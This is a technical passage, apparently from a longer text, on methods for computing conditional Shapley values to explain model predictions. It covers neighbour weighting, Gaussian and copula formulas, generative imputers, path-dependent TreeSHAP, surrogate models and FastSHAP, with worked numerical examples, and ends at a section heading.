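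Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, justify using an average on the grounds that it predicts accurately. They want v(S) to be close to f(x) when only the features in S are known, and the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. In the example, a guess of c for the output has an expected squared error of 0.9 (1 − c)² + 0.1 c², which is smallest at c = 0.9, where it is 0.09. The marginal score of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. Minimizing absolute error instead would give the conditional median, which is 1 here, and Aas and colleagues accept that the median may also be appropriate.

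The conditional expectation also uses only inputs that plausibly occur. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model uses body mass index, but only the person's weight is known. The conditional expectation averages over the indexes of people of about that weight, while the marginal expectation would pair a very heavy person with the index of a very thin one. In the two-feature example, the marginal v({2}) gives half its weight to the input (0,1), which makes up 5% of the data. The conditional v({2}) gives it 10%, its share among cases whose second feature is 1.

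### An argument from the rules of probability

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give a more ambitious defence in *Explaining by Removing*. They consider every function F that scores partial inputs, doesn't depend on the values of the missing features, and agrees with f when all features are known. Suppose f estimates the probability of some outcome Y, such as a loan default. F(x_S) should then estimate the probability of Y given x_S. These estimates must follow the rules of probability. The probability that one of several mutually exclusive events occurs must equal the sum of their probabilities, and a conditional probability must equal the joint probability divided by the probability of the condition. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of the data, the only F that satisfies these rules is the conditional expectation.

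For each way of filling in the missing values, the probability that those values occur together with Y, given x_S, is the probability of the values given x_S times f evaluated on the completed input. The different ways of filling in the values are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so the probability of Y given x_S is the sum of these products, which is the average of f over the conditional distribution. The same holds for regression models, with the expected outcome in place of the probability.

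The marginal expectation breaks these rules in the two-feature example. Let f be the probability of Y. The marginal score gives Y a probability of 0.5 when the second feature is 1. The second feature is 1 in half of cases, so Y should occur with it in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. Under the model and the data, the figure is 45%.

Some of the other ways to fill in missing features also obey the rules, but for a hypothetical population, so they give a coherent explanation of how the model would behave in that population. Drawing every missing feature separately fits a population in which all features are independent. Uniform sampling fits one in which features are independent and every value of a feature is equally common. A fixed baseline fits a population whose members are all copies of the baseline.

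The theorem establishes how to score a coalition if missing features are treated as unknown and v(S) is a probability estimate about cases in the data. It doesn't show that missing features must be treated this way. If v(S) is instead the average result of setting some inputs by hand, as Janzing and colleagues hold, the scores don't need to be consistent with each other as conditional probabilities.

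### Information about the prediction

People often describe an attribution as the amount of information a feature carries. Covert and colleagues make this precise for optimal models, where f(x) is the true probability of the outcome given all the features. The conditional expectation v(S) is then the true probability given the features in S, which is the best possible prediction from those features alone.

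The link to information theory is closest when a coalition's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the outcome that occurred. Apart from a constant, this score is the pointwise mutual information between the known features and the outcome, which measures how much less surprising the outcome is to someone who knows those features. Suppose that in the two-feature example the outcome always equals the first feature, so that f is optimal. For the input (1,1), the probability of the observed outcome is 0.5 with nothing known, 0.9 with the second feature known, and 1 with the first feature known. The first feature alone therefore provides log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit, and the second alone provides log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85 bits. Most of this information overlaps, so both features together provide only 1 bit. The Shapley values divide this total into 0.58 bits for the first feature and 0.42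 for the second.

Covert and colleagues concede that real models are rarely optimal, but note that standard training pushes models towards optimality. One of their results doesn't require an optimal model. If a coalition is scored by how closely the partial prediction matches the full one, the score measures how much information the coalition carries about the model's output. With a poor model, a feature can therefore carry a lot of information about the prediction and little about the outcome. This is still useful for detecting hidden influences. For example, a lender whose model no longer uses ethnicity may still want to know whether its scores are related to ethnicity through other features. Covert and colleagues say that other approaches may be preferable for users who want to know how the model calculates its output.

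### An unknown distribution for every coalition

Computing v(S) requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, which a dataset does not supply directly. Each coalition needs its own distribution, which also depends on the values of the known features. With 10 features, there are 1,022 coalitions, excluding the empty and full ones.

The sampling methods all have the same final step. They draw K sets of values for the missing features, run the model on each completed input, and average the outputs:

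v(S) ≈ (1/K) × sum over k of f(x_S, kth draw of the missing features)

This estimate has two sources of error. Chance variation between draws shrinks as K grows. An error in the distribution remains however many draws one takes. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, sort the sampling methods by how they obtain the distribution. One can assume independence, which leads back to the marginal expectation, look for similar cases in the data, assume a mathematical form for the data, or train a model that generates missing values. (Regression methods estimate the average itself and need no draws.)

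Sampling has a practical advantage because the distribution of the features does not depend on the model. Chen and colleagues note that a good generator of missing values for a popular dataset could be reused to explain any model of that data. However, every score requires many runs of the model.

### Matching and nearly matching rows

The obvious estimate averages the model's outputs over the rows of the dataset that match x on the known features. It assumes nothing about how the data is distributed, and it converges to the right answer as the number of matching rows grows. It works well with two binary features and a few thousand rows.

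Averaging over matching rows fails when too few rows match. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. The only person in the dataset with exactly that height may be the one whose prediction is being explained. If this happens for every feature, v(S) equals f(x) for every coalition except the empty one. Whichever feature is added first then contributes the entire difference between f(x) and the average, and later features contribute nothing. Each feature is equally likely to be added first, so all of them get the same attribution, whatever the model does. The same problem arises with discrete features when there are enough of them. Fifteen binary features have 32,768 possible combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 rows has less than one row per combination on average.

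One remedy is to accept near matches, such as everyone within 0.025 feet of the person's height. Aas and colleagues use a smoother version, in which each row r counts according to its distance from x on the known features:

D² = (x_S − r_S)ᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ (x_S − r_S) / |S|

weight = exp( −D² / 2σ² )

Here Σ_S is the covariance matrix of the known features, which puts them on a common scale and allows for correlations between them. If only one feature is known, D is the difference between its values in x and in the row, measured in standard deviations. The method takes the missing values from the rows with the largest weights, stopping once these rows hold, say, 90% of the total weight. The known features keep their values from x.

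The number σ, called the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. At σ = 0.1, a person whose height differs by 0.1 standard deviations has 61% of the weight of an exact match, and one who differs by 0.3 has 1%. A small bandwidth gives few rows any influence, which makes the estimate noisy. A large one gives more weight to people who are not very similar, which biases the estimate towards the marginal expectation, and the two converge as σ grows. Aas and colleagues chose σ with a statistical criterion that balances fit against complexity. Choosing it separately for every coalition and every prediction is slow, so they also tried one bandwidth for all coalitions of the same size, and a fixed value of 0.1.

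The method assumes that people who are similar on the known features have similar distributions of the missing ones. That is usually reasonable, but when many features are known, even the nearest row may be far away. In experiments by Aas and colleagues, neighbours worked well with up to about three known features, and methods that assume a form for the data's distribution did better beyond that. The distance formula is meant for numerical features, so categories such as occupation need to be coded as numbers first.

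### Assuming a shape for the data

If the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the formula for the missing features is exact, and the data are only needed to estimate averages and covariances. Given x_S, the missing features are again Gaussian, with

mean = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_rest,rest − Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ Σ_S,rest

where μ stands for averages and Σ for covariances. The first line moves the expected values of the missing features up or down according to how unusual the known ones are. The second reduces their spread, because the known features have removed some of the uncertainty.

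Suppose a credit model is f = 3 × income + savings, where both features are measured in standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of 0.8. If one feature is missing, the mean formula gives its expected value as 0.8 times the known value, and its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. An applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 2, so f = 5. Aas and colleagues show that for a linear model it is enough to put the missing feature's expected value into f.

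| Known | Expected income | Expected savings | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 1 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Savings | 1.6 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Income gets ½ × 3.8 + ½ × (5 − 6.8) = 1, and savings get ½ × 6.8 + ½ × (5 − 3.8) = 4. The marginal expectation gives 3 and 2, so the two methods rank the features in opposite order. Given savings of 2, the expected income is 1.6, so learning that the actual income is only 1 lowers the estimate from 6.8 to 5.

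If a model isn't linear, we need to draw values for the missing features and average the model's outputs. Suppose another model outputs 10 if income exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. When savings are known to be 2, income has mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6, so it exceeds 1 with probability 84%, and v(S) is 8.4. Running the model once at the expected income would give 10.

The Gaussian method gives the correct v({2}) of 0.9 even in the two-feature example, where the features are binary, because f is linear there and the formula gets the conditional mean right. The individual draws would be impossible values such as 0.7 or 1.2, and a model with odd outputs at those values would get a wrong score. In general, the error comes from assuming that the expected values of the missing features change linearly with the known features, and that the remaining spread is the same for every input. Where these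 assumptions are false, collecting more data doesn't remove the error.

Incomes, for one, are far from Gaussian, because most are modest and a few are enormous. A Gaussian copula keeps the actual distribution of each feature and uses the Gaussian only for the links between them. It works in three steps:

- Replace each value by its percentile in the data, and the percentile by the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian. An income at the 84th percentile becomes 1.
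- Draw the missing features with the Gaussian formula. If the correlation between the transformed features is 0.8, a typical draw for savings is 0.8.
- Convert the draws back. A value of 0.8 is at the 79th percentile, so the draw becomes the amount of savings at the 79th percentile of the data.

The values stay within the range of the data, but the copula describes the whole relationship between two features with a single correlation. Suppose a medical risk is high for the very young and the very old and low in between. The correlation between age and that risk may be close to zero, and the copula would then treat the two as unrelated and return the marginal expectation.

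*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) adds two less familiar distributions, which allow for skewed data and extreme values but have parameters that are harder to estimate. The distributional methods in the study can't handle categorical features unless the categories are coded as numbers. These methods are among the most accurate when the assumed distribution fits the data, but Olsen and Christensen found a notable drop in accuracy when they replaced Gaussian data with data from a skewed distribution.

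Since neighbours suit small coalitions and the Gaussian formula suits large ones, Aas and colleagues combined them, using neighbours for up to three known features and the Gaussian formula for the rest. They applied this to a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. The attributions were close to those from the marginal expectation for features that were nearly independent of all the others, but very different for features with strong links to others. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk the most according to the combined method lowered it the most according to the marginal expectation. The two methods can therefore give a customer opposite explanations of the same prediction, although this case can't show that the combined estimate was accurate, because nobody knows the true conditional distribution of these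 data.

### Models that generate the missing values

Two other methods learn the distribution without assuming a formula for it, and both accept a mix of numerical and categorical features. One uses conditional inference trees, which Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas applied to this problem in 2020. As Olsen and colleagues describe it, the method grows one tree for each coalition, which predicts all the missing features together from the known ones. At each step, the method uses a statistical test to find the known feature with the clearest link to the missing ones, then splits the data on that feature. The tree stops growing when no link is significant. To score an input, the method follows its known features down to a leaf and draws the missing values from the training rows there.

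In the two-feature example, the tree for the coalition {2} splits on the second feature. In the leaf where that feature is 1, about 90% of the training rows have a first feature of 1, so the estimate is close to 0.9. The method assumes that within a leaf the known features no longer matter. Large leaves bias the estimate because they mix people who differ, and small leaves make it noisy because they contain few rows. With 20 features, the method would also need more than a million trees.

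VAEAC, short for variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning, needs only one model for all coalitions. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each row into a probability distribution over a few latent variables, then reconstructs the row from a draw of those variables. VAEAC extends this to partial inputs. Some features in each training row are hidden, and the network learns to generate plausible values for them from the rest. After training, the network can take x_S, with the other features marked as hidden, and generate any number of sets of values for them.

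This assumes that one network can learn a huge number of conditional distributions from a limited dataset. The network's errors come from imperfect training and may be worse for some coalitions than for others. Training is also random, so two networks trained on the same data will give somewhat different scores. Chen and colleagues still regard generative models as more promising than matching or distributional formulas, but they warn that it is hard to tell whether such a model is accurate for all coalitions. With real data, the true conditional distributions are not available for comparison.

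### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

Path-dependent TreeSHAP is a shortcut for models made of decision trees that needs no extra model and no background data. SHAP uses it for trees when the user supplies no background data. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in their 2017 paper on trees. At each test of a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training rows. The score is the weighted average of the leaves it reaches. Lundberg and Lee also found a way to do this for all coalitions at once, so the running time doesn't double with each additional feature.

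The counts contain some of the dependence between features, because the count at each branch covers only the rows that passed the tests above it. Take the earlier loan tree, with its outputs of 0 for a low income, 10 for a high income with low debts, and 4 for a high income with high debts. Suppose there were 100 training rows, in which income and debts are strongly related:

| | Low debts | High debts |
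|---|---|---|
| High income | 40 | 10 |
| Low income | 10 | 40 |

The applicant has a high income and low debts, so the prediction is 10. The average prediction over all rows is 4.4. The tree tests income first. If only income is known, the method follows the branch for high income, where 40 of the 50 rows have low debts. The score is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, which is exactly the conditional expectation.

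If only debts are known, and they are low, the method reaches the income test first and sends half the weight down each branch, because half of all rows have a high income. The score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. But 40 of the 50 rows with low debts have a high income, so the conditional expectation is 8. The score is wrong because knowing a feature changes the weights only at tests further down the tree, and the income test comes before the debts test.

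Another tree could give the same output for every input but test debts before income. The errors would then fall on the other feature.

| Method | v(income) | v(debts) | Income gets | Debts get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 8.8 | 8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Marginal expectation | 7 | 5 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Path-dependent, income tested first | 8.8 | 5 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Path-dependent, debts tested first | 7 | 8 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

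The two trees compute the same function and have the same training data, yet income gets five times as much credit as debts in one tree and less credit than debts in the other. In this example, both sets of attributions are further from the conditional attributions than the marginal ones are. Such errors may partly cancel in a large collection of trees that test features in different orders, but they are not guaranteed to. Covert and colleagues describe the method as a rough approximation of the conditional distribution and list it as not consistent with any distribution. In one simulation with ten dependent features, Aas and colleagues found that its attributions were hardly any closer to the conditional Shapley values than those from the marginal expectation.

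The error is also easy to overlook because the method gives the same numbers every time. In the two-feature example, a tree for f needs only one test, on the first feature. Its branch counts contain no information about the second feature, so the method gives v({2}) = 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the attributions are (0.5, 0), the same as with the marginal expectation.

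## Training a second model to score partial inputs

The sampling methods estimate a distribution for the missing features, but v(S) is a single number, which a regression can estimate directly. This approach runs the model f on every row of a dataset, then trains a second model to predict those outputs from the features in S alone. The second model's prediction for x_S serves as v(S). This avoids filling in missing values, and f runs only on complete rows from the dataset.

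In 2009, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja tried retraining, and fitted each new classifier to the actual outcomes. If the second model is instead trained to predict the output of f, the scores describe f, as long as the second model predicts that output about as well as x_S allows.

### Why the best prediction is the conditional expectation

Let g be any function of the known features, and write m(x_S) for the conditional expectation E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. The mean squared error of g splits into two parts:

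E[ (f(X) − g(X_S))² ] = E[ (f(X) − m(X_S))² ] + E[ (m(X_S) − g(X_S))² ]

The error f − g equals (f − m) + (m − g), so its square is (f − m)² + (m − g)² plus a cross term, 2(f − m)(m − g). Among cases that share the same x_S, m − g is constant and f − m averages zero by the definition of m, so the cross term averages zero. The average of (f − m)² doesn't depend on g, and the average of (m − g)² is zero only if g equals m. The conditional expectation m therefore has the smallest average squared error of any function of x_S. A regression that minimises squared error will approach m, given enough data and a flexible enough form.

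The first term is the lowest loss that training can reach, because inputs with the same x_S can have different outputs. In the two-feature example, this minimum is 0.09 when only the second feature is known and its value is 1. A second model with a training loss of 0.1 could therefore be nearly perfect or poor, depending on the minimum.

Classifiers usually output a probability f_y for each class y, and developers often train with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they are equal:

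KL( f(X) ‖ g(X_S) ) = sum over y of f_y(X) log f_y(X) − sum over y of f_y(X) log g_y(X_S)

The first sum doesn't depend on g. The second, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy, so the same g minimizes both losses. All cases that share x_S have the same g_y, so averaging the cross-entropy over them gives −sum over y of m_y log g_y, where m_y is the conditional expectation of f_y. This equals a constant plus KL(m ‖ g), which is smallest when g = m. In the two-feature example, a guess of c for the probability of an output of 1 has an average loss of −0.9 log c − 0.1 log(1 − c), which is again smallest at c = 0.9.

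Both losses therefore lead to the same v, whereas absolute error would lead to the conditional median.

### One regression per coalition

The simplest approach is to train a separate regression for each coalition. In the earlier loan example with 100 training rows, a regression of the output on debts predicts 8 for anyone with low debts, which is the correct conditional expectation. Unlike path-dependent TreeSHAP, the regression gives this score whichever feature the tree tests first, because it uses only the tree's outputs.

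The second model can be any kind of regression. Olsen and colleagues tried linear models, smooth additive curves, random forests and boosted trees, among others, and recommend a regression similar in form to f. This is a sensible starting point, but the best prediction from a few features can be more complicated than f. For example, if f is linear and a missing feature has a curved relationship with a known one, the conditional expectation is curved too.

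The main drawback, as with conditional inference trees, is that every coalition needs a model of its own. (Olsen and Christensen avoid the fitting with TabPFN, a network trained in advance to make predictions from new tables.)

Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, make each regression simpler by first fitting one shallow tree to the outputs of f. Within a leaf, a plain additive formula is more likely to be adequate. The score of a coalition combines the leaves:

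v(S) = sum over leaves of P(leaf | x_S) × E[ f(X) | leaf, x_S ]

Where the tree tests a missing feature, a small classifier estimates from the known features which branch the case would take. In the loan example, it would give someone with low debts an 80% chance of a high income, instead of the 50% used by path-dependent TreeSHAP, so v(debts) would be 0.8 × 10 = 8. To limit the number of classifiers, Zhou and colleagues let each one use only a few features, such as the three that matter most for the test. With three, each test needs seven classifiers, however many features the model has, but the branch probabilities don't reflect weaker links to the remaining features.

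### One surrogate for all coalitions

The alternative is a single surrogate model that accepts any partial input. Most models need inputs of a fixed length, so the developer has to fill in the missing features and mark which ones are missing. Olsen and colleagues enlarge the training table so that each row appears once for every coalition, with zeros for the missing features and an extra column per feature that contains 1 if the feature is missing.

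Suppose a loan model uses income, missed payments and years in the current job. One applicant has the values (3, 0, 5), and f gives a repayment probability of 0.7. This applicant contributes six rows:

| Known features | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Income masked | Payments masked | Years masked | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Payments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
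| Years | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Income, payments | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Income, years | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Payments, years | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Without the three mask columns, the first and fourth rows would have identical inputs. But the first belongs to someone whose payment record is unknown, and the fourth to someone who is known never to have missed a payment, which a lender would count in their favor. The surrogate would have to give both rows the same score, somewhere between the two correct ones, and would therefore understate the effect of a clean record.

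A mask value that never occurs in the data also solves this problem and needs no extra columns. For example, −1 works for binary features but not for features measured in standard deviations from the average, where −1 is an ordinary value.

The full table has N × (2^d − 2) rows for a dataset of N rows. With 1,000 rows and 8 features that makes 254,000, and with 16 features it makes 65,534,000. Developers who use neural networks avoid building the table by drawing coalitions at random during training. Each step of the training goes as follows:

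- Draw a row x from the data and compute f(x).
- Draw a coalition S and mask the features outside it.
- Run the surrogate on the masked row.
- Compare its prediction with f(x) and adjust the surrogate to reduce the loss.

In the two-feature example, suppose the draw is (0,1) and only the second feature is known. The surrogate receives "unknown, 1" and currently predicts 0.7. The target is f(0,1) = 0, so the squared error is 0.49 and the adjustment lowers the prediction. If the draw is (1,1) with the same coalition, the surrogate receives the same input, but the target is 1, so the adjustment raises the prediction. The draw (1,1) comes up nine times as often as (0,1). With squared error, each adjustment is proportional to the error, so the prediction settles at 0.9, where nine upward adjustments for errors of 0.1 cancel one downward adjustment for an error of 0.9.

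*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* objects that training a surrogate is even harder than training f. The objection has some merit, since the surrogate has to predict well for every coalition, including the one with all features known, where it has to match f. But the surrogate's targets can be produced just by running f, so unlabelled data are as useful as labelled data. Training can also start from a copy of f. Whether the surrogate is good enough therefore depends on the application, and this is hard to judge when the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

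### How often to draw each coalition

Surrogates have limited capacity and training time, so they become most accurate on the coalitions drawn most often in training. The rule for drawing coalitions wouldn't matter for a perfectly flexible surrogate with unlimited data. The conditional expectation minimises the loss for each coalition separately, so such a surrogate would reach it for every coalition the rule can draw.

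Three rules are common. The first gives every coalition the same chance, which amounts to tossing a coin for each feature. The second draws the size of the coalition first, with all sizes equally likely, and then draws the members. The third uses the Shapley kernel, which leaves out the empty and full coalitions and gives size k a probability proportional to 1/(k(d − k)). With ten features, the shares of draws at three sizes are as follows:

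| Rule | 1 feature known | 5 features known | 9 features known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every coalition equally likely | 1.0% | 24.6% | 1.0% |
| Every size equally likely | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Shapley kernel | 19.6% | 7.1% | 19.6% |

Choosing the known features by coin toss concentrates training on medium-sized coalitions, and more so as features are added. With 196 features, nearly all draws have between 77 and 119 known features, so the surrogate is trained on very few nearly empty or nearly full inputs. Yet the Shapley formula gives these inputs the largest individual weights. With ten features, each coalition of one feature has a weight of 1/90, and each coalition of five has a weight of 1/1,260. The weights for each size add up to the same total, so drawing all sizes equally often matches the formula best.

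### What an error in the score does to the attributions

A perfect surrogate for the two-feature example gives 0.5 with nothing known, 0.9 with only the second feature known to be 1, and 1 otherwise. The attributions are then (0.3, 0.2), the same as those from the exact conditional distribution. An error of 0.1 in one score changes them as follows:

| Surrogate | v(∅) | v({2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
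| Perfect | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| v({2}) too high | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| v({2}) too low | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| v(∅) too high | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

An error in v({2}) shifts credit equal to half the error from one feature to the other. If the surrogate gives 1.0 instead of 0.9, the two features get equal credit, although f uses only one of them. The attributions still sum to 0.5, so checking their sum would not reveal the error. An error in v(∅) does change the sum, but v(∅) is easy to get right without a surrogate by averaging f over the data.

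A surrogate can also get v({1}) wrong because it never runs f when it scores an input. If it gave 0.95 instead of 1, the attributions would change to (0.275, 0.225).

### The surrogate on real data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) brought the surrogate into use for Shapley values in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers on squared error, replaced missing features with −1, and sampled coalitions according to the weights in the Shapley formula. They compared the surrogate with the marginal expectation and with a generative model of the missing values related to VAEAC. The table gives the mean squared difference between v(S) and f(x) on held-out data.

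| Data | Marginal expectation | Generative model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The surrogate had the lowest error on all four datasets, as expected, because its training minimises this error. Its results also varied less than the generative model's when Frye and colleagues repeated the training ten times. The comparison with the marginal expectation is less informative, because its defenders never meant it to predict f(x) from partial information.

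The drug data have only ten features, all binary, so Frye and colleagues could compute the conditional expectation from matching rows. Its error was 0.0436, the minimum possible. For squared error, the excess over this minimum is the mean squared distance between an estimate and the conditional expectation. The excess was 0.0005 for the surrogate and 0.01 for the generative model, which correspond to typical errors in v(S) of about 0.02 and 0.1. The minimum is unknown for the other three datasets, so the table shows that the surrogate was closer to the conditional expectation than the generative model was, but not how close.

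The surrogate also reduces the computation needed to explain predictions, because it scores a partial input in one run. In these experiments, it needed roughly a tenth as many model runs as the generative model for the same sampling precision. But each model needs its own surrogate, whereas a generative model can be reused across models.

### Learning the Shapley values as well

Scoring a partial input with a good surrogate takes little compute, but a Shapley value still combines a great many scores. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains another network, the explainer, to learn the Shapley values of v, the function the surrogate learns. The explainer takes a complete input and outputs its Shapley values in one run.

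One might expect the explainer to need training examples with known Shapley values, which would be very expensive. Jethani and colleagues avoid this with a result from 1988: the Shapley values are the numbers φᵢ that minimise

average over S of ( v(S) − v(∅) − sum of φᵢ over i in S )²

where S follows the Shapley kernel and the φᵢ have to add up to v(all features) − v(∅). In other words, they are the best additive approximation to v under these weights. KernelSHAP, a sampling method from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, solves this problem afresh for every input.

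With two features, sampling from the kernel gives only the coalitions {1} and {2}, with equal probability. In the two-feature example, v({1}) − v(∅) is 0.5 and v({2}) − v(∅) is 0.4. Using these values as the attributions would make the error zero, but they add up to 0.9 instead of the required 0.5. Subtracting 0.2 from each meets the required total with the least error and gives (0.3, 0.2).

FastSHAP trains the explainer to minimize the same squared error. At each step, the program draws an input, a class and a coalition S, and the explainer outputs an attribution for each feature. The program adds the same amount to each attribution so that they have the required total, compares their sum over S with v(S) − v(∅), and updates the explainer. To reduce noise, it can pair each coalition with its complement. By default, v is a surrogate trained with the KL loss on coalitions drawn from the Shapley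 kernel, with missing features set to a value that doesn't occur in the data.

Jethani and colleagues tested the explainer on tables of census, marketing, bankruptcy and news data, with 12 to 96 features. As the ground truth, they used attributions from KernelSHAP, run until it converged. To match the accuracy of one run of the explainer, the best sampling method needed at least 200 evaluations of v, and the original KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 on three of the datasets. On the marketing data, they also trained explainers for v defined by the marginal expectation and by a fixed baseline, with similar reductions in evaluations. So the explainer can be used without the conditional expectation. But the reference values in each test came from the same v used to train the explainer, so these tests measure only errors in the second step, not errors in the surrogate.

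Training takes most of FastSHAP's time on images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, FastSHAP trained for 694 minutes and then explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes. KernelSHAP with a surrogate took 460 minutes to explain the same images, so FastSHAP is faster overall for more than about 1,500 images. Jethani and colleagues did not force the attributions to add up in the image experiments. When they kept only the pixels with the highest attributions, KernelSHAP with the surrogate preserved the model's predictions better than FastSHAP (an average agreement of 0.86 against 0.78). Removing the highest-ranked pixels harmed the predictions more with FastSHAP's ranking than with KernelSHAP's.

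#### Images as sets of patches

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, adapted both steps to vision transformers. These networks split an image into patches, 196 in this case, and combine information across them through a mechanism called attention. Setting attention to zero for a missing patch removes it without filler colour, so the network no longer processes a black cat and a missing cat in the same way.

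With attention masking alone, an ordinary transformer's predictions changed little when fewer than a quarter of the patches were missing, but moved further from its full-image predictions as more were removed. Covert and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the classifier on masked images with the KL loss, drawing all coalition sizes equally often. (A classifier trained on masked images from the start can serve as its own surrogate.) After the same training, blacking out patches worked about as well as attention masking. Training on partial images thus seems to matter more than how the patches are hidden.

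They also proved a bound on the explainer's error. The average distance between its output and the true Shapley values of v is at most

√( 2 H (L − L*) )

where L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss that the exact Shapley values would have, and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1), or about 5.9 for 196 patches. Reducing the loss therefore does bring the explainer closer to the Shapley values. But L* is normally unknown, so the bound doesn't tell a user how accurate a finished explainer is, and it covers only the explainer, not the surrogate. In a direct comparison, the explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 evaluations per image.

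In *FW-Shapley*, Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025) train the explainer to estimate weighted Shapley values instead of ordinary ones. Weighted Shapley values can give small coalitions more influence than large ones, or the reverse, and need not add up to v(all features) − v(∅). They report a 27% average improvement over FastSHAP on a test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels, with the same running time. This doesn't mean their explainer estimates ordinary Shapley values better, because it is trained to estimate a different quantity. They train their surrogate with the KL loss on uniformly random coalitions, on the grounds that this sampling rule doesn't affect the ideal solution.

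#### Agents that act over time

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the two steps to agents that learn by trial and error. To explain why an agent chose an action, they train a surrogate to predict the probability of that action from part of what the agent observes. The surrogate needs to be accurate for the situations the agent meets, which change as the agent learns. Because an accurate surrogate may become inaccurate even if the game stays the same, they keep training it alongside the agent.

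Explaining the agent's success takes another learned model. The score of a coalition is the total reward the agent would expect if it chose its current action from the known features alone and otherwise played as usual. Beechey and Şimşek train one model for the restricted choice, a second for the resulting reward, and a third for the Shapley values. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 situations, they could compute the exact values. All three models came close to these, but each was less accurate when it learned from the previous model's estimates instead of exact values. In versions with up to 36 features, training converged reliably, but there were no exact values to compare with. Beechey and Şimşek point out that a loss close to zero for the explainer would mean only that it had learned to explain the surrogate's approximations.

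They also trained the explainer without the surrogate, replacing v(S) with the agent's action probability in one randomly drawn situation that matches the known features. A single draw is a very noisy estimate of v(S), but the noise averages out over many training steps and doesn't change which attributions minimize the expected loss. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact scores. The method requires draws from the conditional distribution. These are easy to get in a game with 53 situations, but with continuous features there may be no matching case to draw.

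## Training the classifier itself on partial inputs

Surrogates are used because ordinary classifiers aren't trained to score partial inputs. A developer who hasn't trained the classifier yet can avoid this problem by including partial inputs in its training. The score v(S) is then the classifier's own output, so the developer doesn't have to choose a filler or estimate a distribution.

### A separate model for every coalition

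Lipovetsky and Conklin (for regression) and Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (for classification, in 2009) fitted a separate model to the features in each subset S and used it to compute the score v(S). Chen and colleagues note that these scores are exact conditional expectations if every model is the best possible one for its features.

Training a separate model for every subset of features is feasible for linear regressions, which take a fraction of a second to fit, but it soon becomes impractical for neural networks. At one minute per model, 20 features would take two years.

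A faster computer wouldn't answer the other objection, which is that 2^d models don't explain one. The deployed model is at most one of them, and the other scores come from models that nobody uses. Suppose that in the two-feature example the label, meaning the true outcome that a classifier learns to predict, always equals the second feature. The deployed model still outputs the first feature. It is right in 90% of cases, so it could easily pass for a good model. For the input (1,1), the two sources of scores disagree:

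| Source of the scores | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the label | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Surrogate of the deployed model | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Both rows use conditional expectations, and both models output 1 for the full input. The first row describes how the features predict the outcome, which a scientist studying the data may want to know. Someone asking why the deployed model gave this output needs the second row.

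Separate training also adds noise, because v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) compares two models, and two training runs rarely give identical predictions. If a new random seed typically moves a prediction by 0.02, a useless feature can appear to add or subtract about that much whenever it joins a coalition. Averaging over many coalitions reduces this noise but may not remove it all.

### Hiding features at random

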